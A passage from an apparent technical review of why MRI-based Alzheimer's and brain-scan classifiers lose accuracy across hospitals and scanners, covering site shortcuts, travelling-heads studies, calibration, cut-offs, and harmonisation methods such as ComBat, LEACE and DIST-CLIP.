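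Bron, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-cohort generalizability of deep and conventional machine learning for MRI-based diagnosis*, report results that let us compare this loss with the loss from changing hospitals. Their linear classifier had an AUC of 0.940 for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from health in ADNI. The AUC fell to 0.896 for diagnosing patients in Dutch hospitals, and to 0.756 for predicting which ADNI participants with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's. Changing the task within ADNI therefore lowered the AUC about four times as much as changing the country. Severity isn't the only reason, since predicting a future diagnosis is harder in itself.

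### Research scans and clinical scans

An early study of many cohorts avoided some of these difficulties by choosing a different label, a radiologist's rating of atrophy in and around the hippocampus on a scale from 0 to 4. Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, tested a network that predicts this rating. One radiologist rated all 3,117 scans, so the label meant the same thing at every hospital.

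They measured agreement with the radiologist by weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ |i − j| · Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ |i − j| · Eᵢⱼ)

Oᵢⱼ is the share of scans that the radiologist rated i and the network rated j, and Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between two radiologists typically scores 0.6 to 0.8.

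After training on ADNI alone, the network scored 0.67 on other ADNI scans and 0.66 on AddNeuroMed, a European research cohort with deliberately similar scanning protocols. It scored 0.62 on routine scans from a Swedish memory clinic (MemClin) and 0.58 on 645 routine scans from 12 European centres that study dementia with Lewy bodies.

The last figure does not show the large difference between centres. The researchers chose two centres, each with a single 3-tesla scanner, and trained further versions of the network without scans from either. The table gives kappa and, in the last column, the mean squared error in rating points.

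| Training data | ADNI | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Squared error, clinic 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI only | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| ADNI and AddNeuroMed | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| ADNI and MemClin | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| ADNI and the ten other European centres | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| All of these | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

At clinic 1, the network systematically rated atrophy too low, and the contrast between tissues in the images was visibly different from ADNI's. Severity can't explain the poor result there, because 56% of the radiologist's ratings were 0 or 1, compared with 60% at clinic 2 and 51% in the ADNI test set.

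More varied training data helped. For each scan they added, Mårtensson and colleagues removed an ADNI scan with the same rating, so the improvement did not come from a larger training set or a different mix of ratings. For clinic 1, adding research scans similar to ADNI's had almost no effect, whereas adding routine scans from one Swedish clinic raised kappa by 0.19. Even with the most varied training data, performance on clinic 1 remained well below performance on clinic 2.

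Scanner and patient differences can also interact. The ratings of the network trained on ADNI agreed less with the radiologist's for the European centres' Alzheimer's patients (0.52) than for their patients with Lewy body dementia (0.59), even though ADNI is an Alzheimer's study. Mårtensson and colleagues suggest this is because the Alzheimer's patients had more atrophy, and the network underrated severe atrophy the most.

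### Why Bron and colleagues found a smaller drop

Bron and colleagues also trained on ADNI, then tested on 199 Alzheimer's patients and 138 people with subjective cognitive decline (memory complaints without measurable impairment) from eight Dutch university hospitals.

| Classifier | ADNI AUC (95% interval) | Dutch AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.940 (0.924–0.955) | 0.896 (0.855–0.932) |
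| Convolutional network | 0.933 (0.918–0.948) | 0.876 (0.836–0.913) |

They attribute the small size of the drop to similarities between the cohorts. Both studies used many centres, standardised cognitive tests and similar diagnostic criteria. Wen and colleagues likewise found a smaller drop in accuracy on a cohort with inclusion criteria like ADNI's than on one with very different criteria.

Preprocessing may also have helped. These classifiers received grey matter maps, which record how much grey matter each part of the brain contains. The software that identifies tissue types to make these maps removes much of the difference in contrast between scans. Mårtensson and colleagues only aligned each scan and gave it a standard mean and spread, so unfamiliar contrast reached their network. Grey matter maps raised the convolutional network's AUC in ADNI from 0.898 to 0.933 and also improved results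 in the Dutch data. Because the maps helped in both datasets, this doesn't show that they reduced the drop in performance between them.

The scores differ in a way that favours Bron and colleagues. At clinic 1 the network's ratings were too low, and AUC can miss this kind of error. If a similar error occurred at one of the eight Dutch hospitals, the AUC for their pooled data would fall only slightly.

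The Dutch patients may also have been easier to classify. Their average age was 73.1, compared with 63.2 in the comparison group, while in ADNI the gap was less than a year. Brains shrink with age, so a classifier could gain accuracy from age alone. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* reports 90.2% accuracy at detecting Alzheimer's disease in routine American hospital scans, but only 79.2% when the people compared were of similar age. The Dutch result may therefore understate how much accuracy the classifier lost because of the change of hospital.

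The design of the network also affects how well it classifies scans from elsewhere. Song, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer’s disease*, trained five versions of a network on 3,957 people from one Korean hospital, all scanned with the same protocol. The simplest version had an AUC of 0.827 on ADNI. Processing each of the three input slices separately raised this to 0.886, and replacing batch normalisation with normalisation that uses only the current scan's values raised it to 0.927. The final version reached 0.940. No single change raised AUC by more than 0.01 on the Korean hospital's own scans, so tests on those scans barely reflected the improvement on ADNI.

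### From ADNI to OASIS

In *Lightweight 3D CNN for MRI Analysis in Alzheimer’s Disease*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network with only 490,000 parameters on ADNI and tested it on OASIS. They then retrained its last layer on 30 OASIS scans. The table gives accuracy, but how they split the data needs a closer look.

| Task | ADNI | OASIS | Drop in points | OASIS, last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
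| Alzheimer's or healthy | 91.3% | 86.0% | 5.3 | 88.7% |
| Alzheimer's or mild cognitive impairment | 93.4% | 86.4% | 7.0 | 89.1% |
| Mild cognitive impairment or healthy | 94.4% | 87.3% | 7.1 | 89.7% |

The ranking of the tasks in ADNI is odd, because mild cognitive impairment lies between health and Alzheimer's disease and so should be harder to tell from health than Alzheimer's is. Cao and colleagues suggest that early changes are more uniform than those of established disease. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how varied people with mild cognitive impairment are. Of the 859 ADNI participants with the condition in Bron and colleagues' sample, 628 did not develop Alzheimer's within three years.

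Leakage is another possible explanation. The ADNI data contained 2,174 scans from 1,012 people. Cao and colleagues divided the scans into five equal parts for cross-validation, but don't say whether they kept each person's scans together. If they didn't, some test scans came from people whose other scans were used in training, and the ADNI figures are too high. Part of each drop would then come from losing that advantage on OASIS rather than from differences in scanners or patients.

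The OASIS results are too imprecise to establish the ranking. The margin of error for the first task, which had 575 scans, is about three points either way, larger than any difference between the three tasks. It is still surprising that all three were about equally difficult. Cao and colleagues also don't explain how they identified the 243 OASIS cases of mild cognitive impairment, a label missing from the OASIS data that Wen and colleagues used.

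Retraining the last layer added 2.4 to 2.7 points. The paper doesn't report whether the test set excluded the 30 scans, but even if it included all of them and the network memorized every one, they would account for less than one point of the gain.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar datasets

Foundation models might work better on scans from new hospitals because they learn from large collections before anyone trains them for a particular diagnosis. Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested this in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* by leaving out one of 17 public datasets at a time. They left the pretrained networks unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the networks' output.

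Disease labels barely overlap between these datasets, so the classifier had to identify the type of MRI scan, such as T1 or T2. This task is easy, and classifiers could do it within a single dataset using any model's output. Most failed on a dataset they had not trained on, except those using 3DINO or SAM-Med3D, two models pretrained on many organs. Those using BrainIAC or BrainFM, which specialise in brains, did no better than one using a network with random weights. 3DINO was also the most stable model under simulated artefacts.

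Results for mammography are similar. In a July 2026 benchmark summarised by Luu and Tuchinov, Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on the output of 15 pretrained models, using three mammography datasets, and tested them on twelve others. Pretraining on mammograms did not guarantee robustness, and a general-purpose vision model remained competitive. Testing on twelve outside datasets can show whether a model fails on all of them or only on some.

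Two studies looked at scans from Africa, which are rare in the collections used for pretraining. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (Akinmuleya, Akano and colleagues, 2026) used scans of 88 Nigerians who were healthy or had dementia or Parkinson's disease. Four unchanged foundation models did worse than a network trained from scratch on the task, but that network's best accuracy was only 53.4% (95% confidence interval about 43% to 63%). The study had no comparison cohort from elsewhere, so it can't show that the models did badly because the participants were African.

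*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on brain scans from African and other cohorts. BrainIAC had the best AUC for detecting dementia in Nigerian scans, 0.86, but foundation models improved only a little on a network trained from scratch. They helped more consistently with outlining tumours. Results on African cohorts were sometimes better and sometimes worse than on others, and the differences seemed to depend more on dataset size than on where the data came from.

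In these comparisons, the African and Western scans differ in equipment as well as in patients. The Nigerian tumour scans came from 1.5-tesla scanners, and Mielcarz and colleagues note that more of the voxels in these scans contain artefacts than in the Western cohort. If a model did worse on the Nigerian scans, the cause could be the scanners rather than the patients.

### The same people on several scanners

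Mårtensson and colleagues also ran a small travelling-heads test. Twelve people, nine of them with multiple sclerosis, had two scans on each of three Siemens scanners in one day, getting up and lying down again between scans. Ratings hardly differed between the two scans on the same scanner. For some people, ratings of scans from the 3-tesla scanner differed from those of scans from the two 1.5-tesla scanners, but not always in the same direction. The combination term in the formula above represents this kind of scanner effect, which varies from person to person.

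The network trained on ADNI alone rated many of these people more consistently across scanners than the one trained on varied data, but its ratings were systematically lower and it was less accurate at clinic 1. Consistency across scanners therefore does not prove that the ratings are right. The participants were 38 years old on average, too young to test how well the networks rate the atrophy seen in memory clinics.

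Song and colleagues compared predictions for ten people scanned at two Korean centres, one with a 3-tesla Philips scanner and the other with a 1.5-tesla GE scanner. The average difference in predicted probability between each person's two scans shrank with each change they made to the network. But the scans were 300 days apart on average, so the disease could have progressed between them, and nobody was scanned twice on the same scanner to show how much predictions vary without a change of scanner.

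The largest of these tests used 20 people and eight scanners. According to Luu and Tuchinov, Navarro-González and colleagues (2026) found that pretrained networks were robust to the change of scanner if they had learned from labels such as age or anatomical measurements, but not if they had learned from unlabelled scans, as BrainIAC had. This may be because learning to predict age from scans made on many machines trains a network to ignore differences between the machines.

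*CATNUS* (2025), a method for outlining parts of the thalamus, uses the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) as a score, which suits volumes but not probabilities. Predictions of 1% and 2% have a coefficient of 47%, while predictions of 45% and 55% have a coefficient of 14%, even though only the second pair falls on both sides of a 50% cut-off.

Travelling volunteers can help to separate differences in measurement from differences in recruitment. Yamashita and colleagues, in a functional MRI study that Rahbar (2026) cites in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, call these measurement bias and sampling bias. Let m(A, b) be the average output if hospital A's scanner had scanned hospital B's patients. The difference between the hospitals is then

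m(B, b) − m(A, a) = [m(B, b) − m(A, b)] + [m(A, b) − m(A, a)].

A classifier's average predicted probability can differ between hospitals A and B because of their scanners (measurement bias) or their patients (sampling bias). B's patients were never scanned at A, so the scanner effect can't be measured on them directly, but volunteers scanned at both hospitals can provide an estimate. Suppose the average prediction is 30% for A's patients and 42% for B's, a difference of 12 percentage points, and the volunteers' average rises from 10% at A to 15% at B. The scanners then account for an estimated 5 points of the difference, and recruitment for the other 7.

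That subtraction works only if the scanner affects patients and healthy volunteers equally, and it may not. If B's scanner multiplies everyone's predicted odds of disease by 1.6, a volunteer goes from 10% to 15%, but a borderline patient goes from 45% to 57% and gets a different diagnosis. The volunteers' 5-point rise would then understate measurement bias in patients, so a travelling-heads study for a dementia classifier should include some people with mild disease.

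### Sites, intervals and cut-offs

Thousands of scans from two hospitals still say little about a third. If a classifier's true accuracy varies between sites with a standard deviation of τ, and a test covers K equally large sites and N scans in total, the variance of the average accuracy is about

τ²/K + p(1 − p)/N,

where p is the average accuracy. The table assumes p = 85% and τ = 6 percentage points.

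| Sites | Scans per site | Total scans | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.8 |

Increasing the number of sites tenfold reduces the error by more than half, but the same increase in scans barely reduces it. Luu and Tuchinov follow this logic by comparing models across held-out datasets rather than across their 4,167 scans.

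A hospital thinking of buying the software needs a wider range than the one based on the standard error. With 20 sites, the average accuracy is known to within about 3.5 points, but accuracy at a single new hospital could be between roughly 73% and 97%.

Each site also needs its own result and confidence interval. In Mårtensson and colleagues' study, the pooled kappa was 0.58, but the kappa at clinic 1 was only 0.30. At a small site, the interval helps prevent readers from reading too much into one number. For example, 17 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of 64% to 95%.

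Calibration asks whether the predicted probabilities mean what they should. Of the patients who receive a probability of 70%, about 70% should have the disease. Testers can check this at each site by fitting

log-odds of disease = a + b × (predicted log-odds).

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a = 0 and a slope b = 1. If a is above 0 when b is 1, the classifier underestimates everyone's risk, and if b is below 1, its predictions are too extreme. Neither error changes the AUC at that site as long as b is positive. Luu and Tuchinov mention a study by Germani and colleagues in which calibration differed across ten mammography datasets.

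The cut-off must also stay fixed. Suppose healthy people's scores average 0 and patients' scores average 2.5, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 1.25 gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 89%. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.75, the same cut-off gives a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 98%. A tester who chooses a new cut-off on the new scans gets 89% for both again and misses the drop in sensitivity at the original cut-off.

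Petersen and colleagues chose their cut-offs on validation data. The make-up of the training set seemed to affect accuracy more than AUC, probably because accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Song and colleagues used the cut-off that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but don't say on which data they chose it. If they chose it separately for each test cohort, their external accuracy of 87.6% on ADNI is probably higher than a hospital would get using the software as delivered. A hospital can adjust the cut-off using its own diagnosed patients, but it then needs other patients to test the new cut-off.

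Some systems also reject scans that look unfamiliar, so reports of their accuracy should include the share of scans rejected. The 90.2% accuracy on the American hospital scans covers only 5,564 of 18,914 scans, and the system gave no usable answer for the rest, about seven in ten.

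## Why accuracy falls at a new site, and attempts to remove the cause

A network trained on scans from several hospitals can learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. If one hospital supplied most of the patients and another supplied most of the healthy people, recognising the hospital helps predict the diagnosis. This shortcut fails at a hospital with a different scanner or a different mix of patients.

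Suppose 80% of the patients and 20% of the healthy people in the training set came from hospital A, and the rest came from hospital B. If the scanner's effect on the image doesn't depend on the anatomy, Bayes' rule gives

odds of disease = odds from anatomy × P(site | ill) / P(site | healthy).

The last factor is 4 for hospital A and ¼ for hospital B. If a person's anatomy alone gives odds of 1 to 3 (a probability of 25%), the probability becomes 57% if the scan looks like one of A's and 8% if it looks like one of B's. A new hospital with the same scanner as A would get too many positive results.

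*Correcting differences in multi-site neuroimaging data using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a real case in which a classifier trained on pooled scans separated scans by scanner more than by diagnosis.

### How much a scan reveals about its source

Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020), in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, pooled scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies and trained a classifier to predict which study each person came from, using only a sample of the people in the two largest studies. The classifier received 55 brain volumes and 70 cortical thicknesses for each person, which should describe the brain and not the scanner. It identified the correct study for 71.5% of healthy people, compared with 37.9% for a classifier given only age and sex, and 7.8% by chance. Recruitment may still explain part of the gap between the two classifiers,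 because studies also differ in other participant characteristics, such as education.

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, made the sources much more alike. They took 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, and matched them for age and sex. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with similar settings. After skull stripping, correction of uneven brightness, registration and intensity scaling, a classifier still identified the correct study for 97% to 99% of people.

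Registration made the studies easier to tell apart. Using maps of grey matter, a classifier identified the study with 80% accuracy after rigid registration, which only moves and turns the brain, and 97% after nonlinear registration. Glocker and colleagues suspect that interpolation is the cause. Better alignment might also help the classifier directly, since it can compare a voxel across people more precisely when that voxel contains the same anatomy in everyone.

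They then trained classifiers to tell men from women. Affine registration (last column) also scales and shears the brain, which removes differences in brain size.

| People used for training and testing | Accuracy, rigid | Accuracy, affine |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, with the same mix of men and women | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Both studies, with a strong link between sex and study (80/20) | 85.9% | 84.8% |
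| Women from Cam-CAN only, men from UK Biobank only | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, the classifier predicted sex with 99.0% accuracy, almost the same as the 98.8% for identifying the study from the same images. It could do this by recognizing the study, without learning anything about sex.

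The drop to 62.2% in the last row can't come from a site shortcut, because all the training scans came from one site. A classifier trained and tested within UK Biobank was 81.1% accurate, and one trained and tested within Cam-CAN was 77.7% accurate. So only 3.4 of the 18.9 points lost by moving from UK Biobank to Cam-CAN are due to Cam-CAN scans being harder to classify. The other 15.5 come from the mismatch between training and test scans.

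### Traces of skull stripping

Preprocessing can also add misleading cues. *Pfungst and Clever Hans* (2025) used 990 ADNI scans from 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. All the scans came from 3-tesla scanners, and each person's scans stayed in one set.

The researchers turned the scans into black-and-white images by setting every voxel above a threshold to one and the rest to zero. This removes the fine differences in brightness between grey and white matter. They trained the same network design on each version, with and without skull stripping. The table gives average accuracy, with the threshold as a percentage of typical white matter brightness.

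| Version of the scan | With skull | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing texture from skull-stripped scans made almost no difference at the highest threshold, so the network apparently didn't need texture. Heatmaps pointed to the volume of brain structures and to the edge left by skull stripping. The researchers conclude that the edge is an unintended cue.

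I find the evidence stronger for texture than for the edge. Skull stripping raised accuracy by 10.5 points, but it also removes irrelevant tissue, which should help any network. The highest threshold raised accuracy by 6.8 points on scans that still had their skulls, and so had no edge left by stripping. The edge also follows the brain's outline, which changes with atrophy. A useful control would be to cut every registered brain with the same mask, as Wen and colleagues did, so that the edge is identical for everyone.

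### A site signal without any training

Rahbar, in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, asked whether pretrained networks learn to recognise sites or only pass on site information already in the scan. The main experiment used scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE-I, a collection of scans for autism research. Rahbar fed the scans through three versions of one network and trained a linear classifier to predict the site from the output. One version was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another on CT scans, and the third had random weights.

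The score corrects balanced accuracy for guessing:

d = max(0, (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)),

where K is the number of categories. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect classifier gives 1, whether there are two categories or six. With six sites, for example, a score of 0.95 means a balanced accuracy of 95.8%. The correction makes it easier to compare site with sex or diagnosis, though the comparison is still approximate.

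At the last stage of the network, site scored 0.948 with brain pretraining, 0.926 with CT pretraining and 0.956 with no training at all. Rahbar then dispensed with the network and shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, so that each voxel was about 14 mm wide. Site still scored 0.95, while sex scored only 0.33, which is a balanced accuracy of 66.5%. (This test used 331 people and a single split, so the third comparison is less precise than the others.)

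Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the networks' output left at least 95% of the site score. For six different sites in a second collection, ABIDE-II, the site score was 0.87 with brain pretraining and 0.88 without training. The site signal therefore doesn't depend on pretraining, at least for this design.

Rahbar neither registered the scans nor removed the skull. A site that usually places the head a little higher in the frame, or includes more neck, might be recognisable from that alone, even in a very coarse image. Repeating the test on registered scans would show how much position contributes. Position can't be the only cue, because Glocker and colleagues could still identify the study after registering their scans.

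A high site score doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on site. Suppose a diagnostic classifier computes w · z, where z is the network's output and w is a list of weights, and a change of scanner adds s to z. The classifier's output changes by w · s, which is zero if w and s are at right angles, even though a different classifier could identify the site from z perfectly. To test whether a diagnosis depends on site, a tester has to change the site while keeping the anatomy the same, as in a travelling-heads study, or change the link between site and diagnosis, as Glocker and colleagues did for the link between sex and diagnosis.

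### When each dataset uses a different direction

Luu and Tuchinov also investigated why most of their classifiers failed on unfamiliar datasets. Their eight representations were a list of simple image statistics and the output of seven networks, including one with random weights. Within a single dataset, a linear classifier identified the type of MRI scan with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the representation. On a dataset left out of training, balanced accuracy fell to 0.72 for 3DINO, 0.69 for SAM-Med3D and between 0.44 and 0.55 for the other six.

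Being able to identify the dataset from a model's output can't explain the difference, because 3DINO's output was the best both for identifying the dataset and for classifying scans from a new one. Two explanations remain, and they are easy to confuse. A new dataset might shift all the features by the same amount, or the difference between scan types might lie along another direction in the features.

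A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose a classifier is trained on dataset A, where T1 scans have features close to (1, 0) and T2 scans have features close to (−1, 0). It learns to call a scan T1 if its first coordinate is positive. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on equal numbers of T1 and T2 scans from three other datasets, before and after centring, which subtracts each dataset's average from its features.

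| Dataset | T1 average | T2 average | Accuracy before centring | Accuracy after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, displaced | (4, 3) | (2, 3) | 50% | 100% |
| C, turned | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 50% |
| D, displaced and turned | (3, 4) | (3, 2) | 50% | 50% |

Centring moves B's averages to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which match the averages the classifier was trained on. In C, the centre is already at zero, so centring changes nothing. The first coordinate in C carries no information about the scan type. The second separates the types perfectly, but the classifier did not learn to use it.

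Luu and Tuchinov measure this agreement as follows. For dataset d and scan type m, let μ(d, m) be the average feature vector and c(d) the average of those vectors over all the types in the dataset. The offset o(d, m) = μ(d, m) − c(d) describes how a type differs from the others in the same dataset. The direction consistency of a new dataset h is

C(h) = (1/M) Σₘ cos(o(h, m), ō(m)),

where M is the number of types in h and ō(m) is the average offset of type m across the training datasets. Displacement has no effect on C, because the offsets already exclude it. In the example, C is 1 for dataset B and 0 for C and D.

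In the real data, centring did not significantly change accuracy for any representation, even when Luu and Tuchinov used the new dataset's labels to find its centre. Direction consistency had a rank correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on the new dataset. Some correlation is expected because the score and the accuracy test use the same labels. A version that groups the unlabelled scans automatically had a weaker correlation of 0.37 within each representation, but still predicted failures better than the classifier's confidence.

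Agreement between directions isn't enough for high accuracy. BrainIAC's consistency was 0.46, about the same as 3DINO's 0.45, but its accuracy on new datasets was only 0.50. Its scan types differed in the same direction in every dataset, but the difference was too small compared with the variation among scans of the same type.

These results concern scan type, which alters the contrast of the whole image, whereas early Alzheimer's disease causes slight local shrinkage. Luu and Tuchinov repeated the test for predicting sex, which is closer to diagnosis because it depends on anatomy. Balanced accuracy on new datasets was between 0.51 and 0.69, and 3DINO lost most of its advantage. Centring the scans raised the score of the simple image statistics from 0.51 to 0.61, so displacement caused part of that failure. It is not known which cause contributes most to the fall in accuracy when classifying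 Alzheimer's disease.

### Adjusting each site's average and spread

ComBat, a widely used harmonisation method, adjusts each measurement so that its average and spread no longer depend on the site. In simplified form,

adjusted value = e + (value − e − γ) / δ.

Here e is the value expected for a person of that age, sex or diagnosis, γ is the site's shift, and δ is its spread relative to the other sites. Estimates for small sites also use information from the other measurements, which makes them more stable.

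The adjustment can remove signs of disease if e doesn't include the diagnosis. Suppose the hippocampus measures 3.5 cm³ in healthy people and 2.7 cm³ in patients, and the scanners at hospitals A and B have no effect on the measurement. If the hospitals are equally large and have the patient mix from the start of this section, the average is 2.86 cm³ at A and 3.34 cm³ at B. Making the averages equal adds 0.24 cm³ to every measurement at A and subtracts 0.24 cm³ from those at B. The average difference between patients and healthy people shrinks from 0.80 to 0.51 cm³. If A had only patients and B only healthy people, the difference would vanish.

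Including the diagnosis in e avoids this loss if each site has both patients and healthy people. But a clinic doesn't know a new patient's diagnosis, and a researcher who supplies the test patients' diagnoses leaks the answers into the classifier's input. ComBat also needs a group of scans from a new site before it can estimate that site's shift and spread.

In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied ComBat to the output of BrainLM and SwiFT, two models pretrained on functional MRI. The table gives accuracy for ADHD-200, one of their three datasets. It contains scans collected at nine sites from young people with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

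| Model and classifier | Site, before | Site, after | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM, linear | 93.9% | 27.2% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| BrainLM, nonlinear | 89.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| SwiFT, linear | 88.6% | 31.1% | 70.2% | 60.1% |
| SwiFT, nonlinear | 85.1% | 52.2% | 68.4% | 65.8% |

After ComBat, nonlinear classifiers could still identify the site more than half the time. ComBat adjusts each feature separately, so it can leave differences between sites in how features vary together. SwiFT with a linear classifier dropped 10 points on diagnosis, although Tao and colleagues describe the diagnosis results as essentially unchanged.

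The models' diagnoses weren't very accurate to begin with. Of the 760 participants, 488 did not have ADHD, so a program that labeled everyone healthy would be 64% accurate. Two of the sites had no participants with ADHD. A program given only the site, which always chose the more common diagnosis there, would be 67% accurate, about as good as BrainLM. So some of the accuracy SwiFT lost may have come from information about the site rather than the brain.

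Tao and colleagues also built an extreme case from two of the sites. When the patients came from one site and the healthy people from the other, accuracy was 100%, and it stayed at 100% when they swapped the sites. Within the individual sites, accuracy was only 77% and 72%, close to what a program that labeled everyone healthy would get.

### Erasing site from a network's output

Linear erasure removes the directions that a linear classifier can use to predict the site. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a site classifier, finds its direction s (scaled to length 1), and replaces each output z with z − (z · s)s. It then repeats the process on what remains. LEACE removes all the necessary directions in one calculation while changing the output as little as possible.

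Erasing the site direction from the network's output does not reduce the distance between patients and healthy people if the disease direction is at right angles to it. If the angle between the two directions is θ, a fraction sin θ of that distance remains, which is 87% at 60 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees and nothing at 0 degrees.

With Rahbar's brain-pretrained network, INLP lowered the site score from 0.94 to 0.07, and ComBat lowered it to 0. Balanced accuracy for predicting sex at sites left out of training rose from 0.580 to 0.626 with INLP and 0.616 with ComBat, but neither gain was significant. The averaged output contained little information about sex, so there was little to recover.

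Luu and Tuchinov's test is more informative because their representations clearly contained the label. They tried four methods on all eight representations:

- **INLP and LEACE**, which erase dataset directions.
- **CORAL**, which gives every dataset the same averages and the same correlations between features.
- **Adversarial unlearning**, which trains a network to make a second network fail at naming the dataset.

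None of the 32 combinations significantly improved the classification of scan types on new datasets, and seven significantly worsened it. Across the seven networks, LEACE lowered the balanced accuracy of identifying the dataset to between 0.03 and 0.26. It also lowered the accuracy of identifying the scan type within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24, whereas removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 0.05.

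Luu and Tuchinov attribute the loss to the disagreement between datasets. If the separation between T1 and T2 is different in every dataset, it also helps to identify the dataset, so erasing the information that identifies the dataset also erases the separation. The loss may also have a simpler cause, which is that seven of the 17 datasets contain only one type of scan, so recognising the dataset often reveals the type.

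Adversarial unlearning usually minimises

loss = task loss − λ × site loss,

where λ sets how strongly the network should hide the site. With 3DINO, it reduced accuracy on new datasets from 0.72 to 0.51, compared with 0.69 for an untrained network of the same shape. However, the method had to work on 3DINO's fixed output. Unlearning might do better if it could change the network that reads the scan.

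CORAL did help in one case, raising accuracy in classifying sex from 0.51 to 0.65 with the simple image statistics. Centring had already helped in that case, so it may be worth trying first as a quick check on whether alignment can work.

Erasing site directions can do much more damage when the task is to outline brain structures. Rahbar trained a decoder to draw the outlines, then removed the site directions from all five stages of the network that feeds it. At new sites, the Dice overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18, and for the hippocampus from 0.83 to almost zero. Removing random directions left the overlap at 0.83. Rahbar concludes that site and anatomy share directions. But site directions probably carry more of the features' variation than random ones, so removing them also changes the decoder's input more. Retraining the decoder after the removal would show how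 much anatomical information the removal had destroyed.

### Changing the image

Image harmonisation alters scans to make them look similar before other software processes them. DIST-CLIP, the method in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, splits a scan into a map of the anatomy and a code for its contrast. It then combines the map with another scanner's contrast, which the user specifies with an example image or a description of the settings.

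On the ON-Harmony travelling-heads scans, harmonisation reduced the accuracy of site prediction from 0.79 to 0.42, while the average error in age prediction hardly changed, going from 8.80 to 8.89 years. Recruitment can't explain the site signal in a travelling-heads study, so the drop in site accuracy is good evidence that the method removes real scanner effects. The age result is weaker evidence that harmonisation preserved the anatomy. The age error is large compared with the 2.7 to 2.9 years of the models that Gupta and colleagues trained on UK Biobank, and an estimate this coarse might not need the fine detail that harmonisation could damage.

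Damage of that kind occurred when three methods converted T1 scans from hospitals into T2 scans. The outlines of brain structures in the converted scans matched those in the patients' real T2 scans with a Dice score of 0.78 for DIST-CLIP, 0.70 for an older method and 0.38 for another.

The most relevant test for dementia used the anatomical maps alone. A classifier trained on Siemens scans from ADNI had a balanced accuracy on GE scans of 0.60 with the original images and 0.65 with the maps, but the difference was not significant. When all the scans came from one manufacturer, the maps gave a significant gain of about 12%. Since there was less scanner difference to remove in that case, the maps may help mainly by making the image simpler to learn from.

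### Borrowing from other kinds of data

Cognitive test scores don't depend on the MRI scanner, so they could help to steer a network away from scanner differences. Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *PANDA*, put this idea into practice with clinical scores, PET scans and measurements of handwriting. Separate networks turn each kind of data into vectors, and the average vector for each diagnosis becomes a fixed target, called a prototype. An MRI network then trains with an extra loss that pulls each scan towards the prototype for its diagnosis:

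loss = −log [exp(p · μ_y / τ) / Σ_c exp(p · μ_c / τ)].

Here p is the scan's vector, μ_c is the prototype for diagnosis c, y is the true diagnosis, and τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes the prototypes. The trained network needs only an MRI scan as input.

Among the 1,021 ADNI participants, 40% of the Alzheimer's patients and 21% of the healthy people had scans from 1.5-tesla machines, so a classifier could use magnetic field strength as a shortcut. The table gives results for 177 people held out of training, including 37 healthy people with 1.5-tesla scans. False positives are healthy people classified as having Alzheimer's.

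| Network | AUC | AUC, 1.5 tesla | False positives, 1.5 tesla | False positives, 3 tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly fixed, MRI only | 0.789 | 0.695 | 52% | 14% |
| Partly fixed, clinical-score prototypes | 0.790 | 0.703 | 28% | 14% |
| Partly fixed, all prototypes | 0.868 | 0.783 | 27% | 8% |
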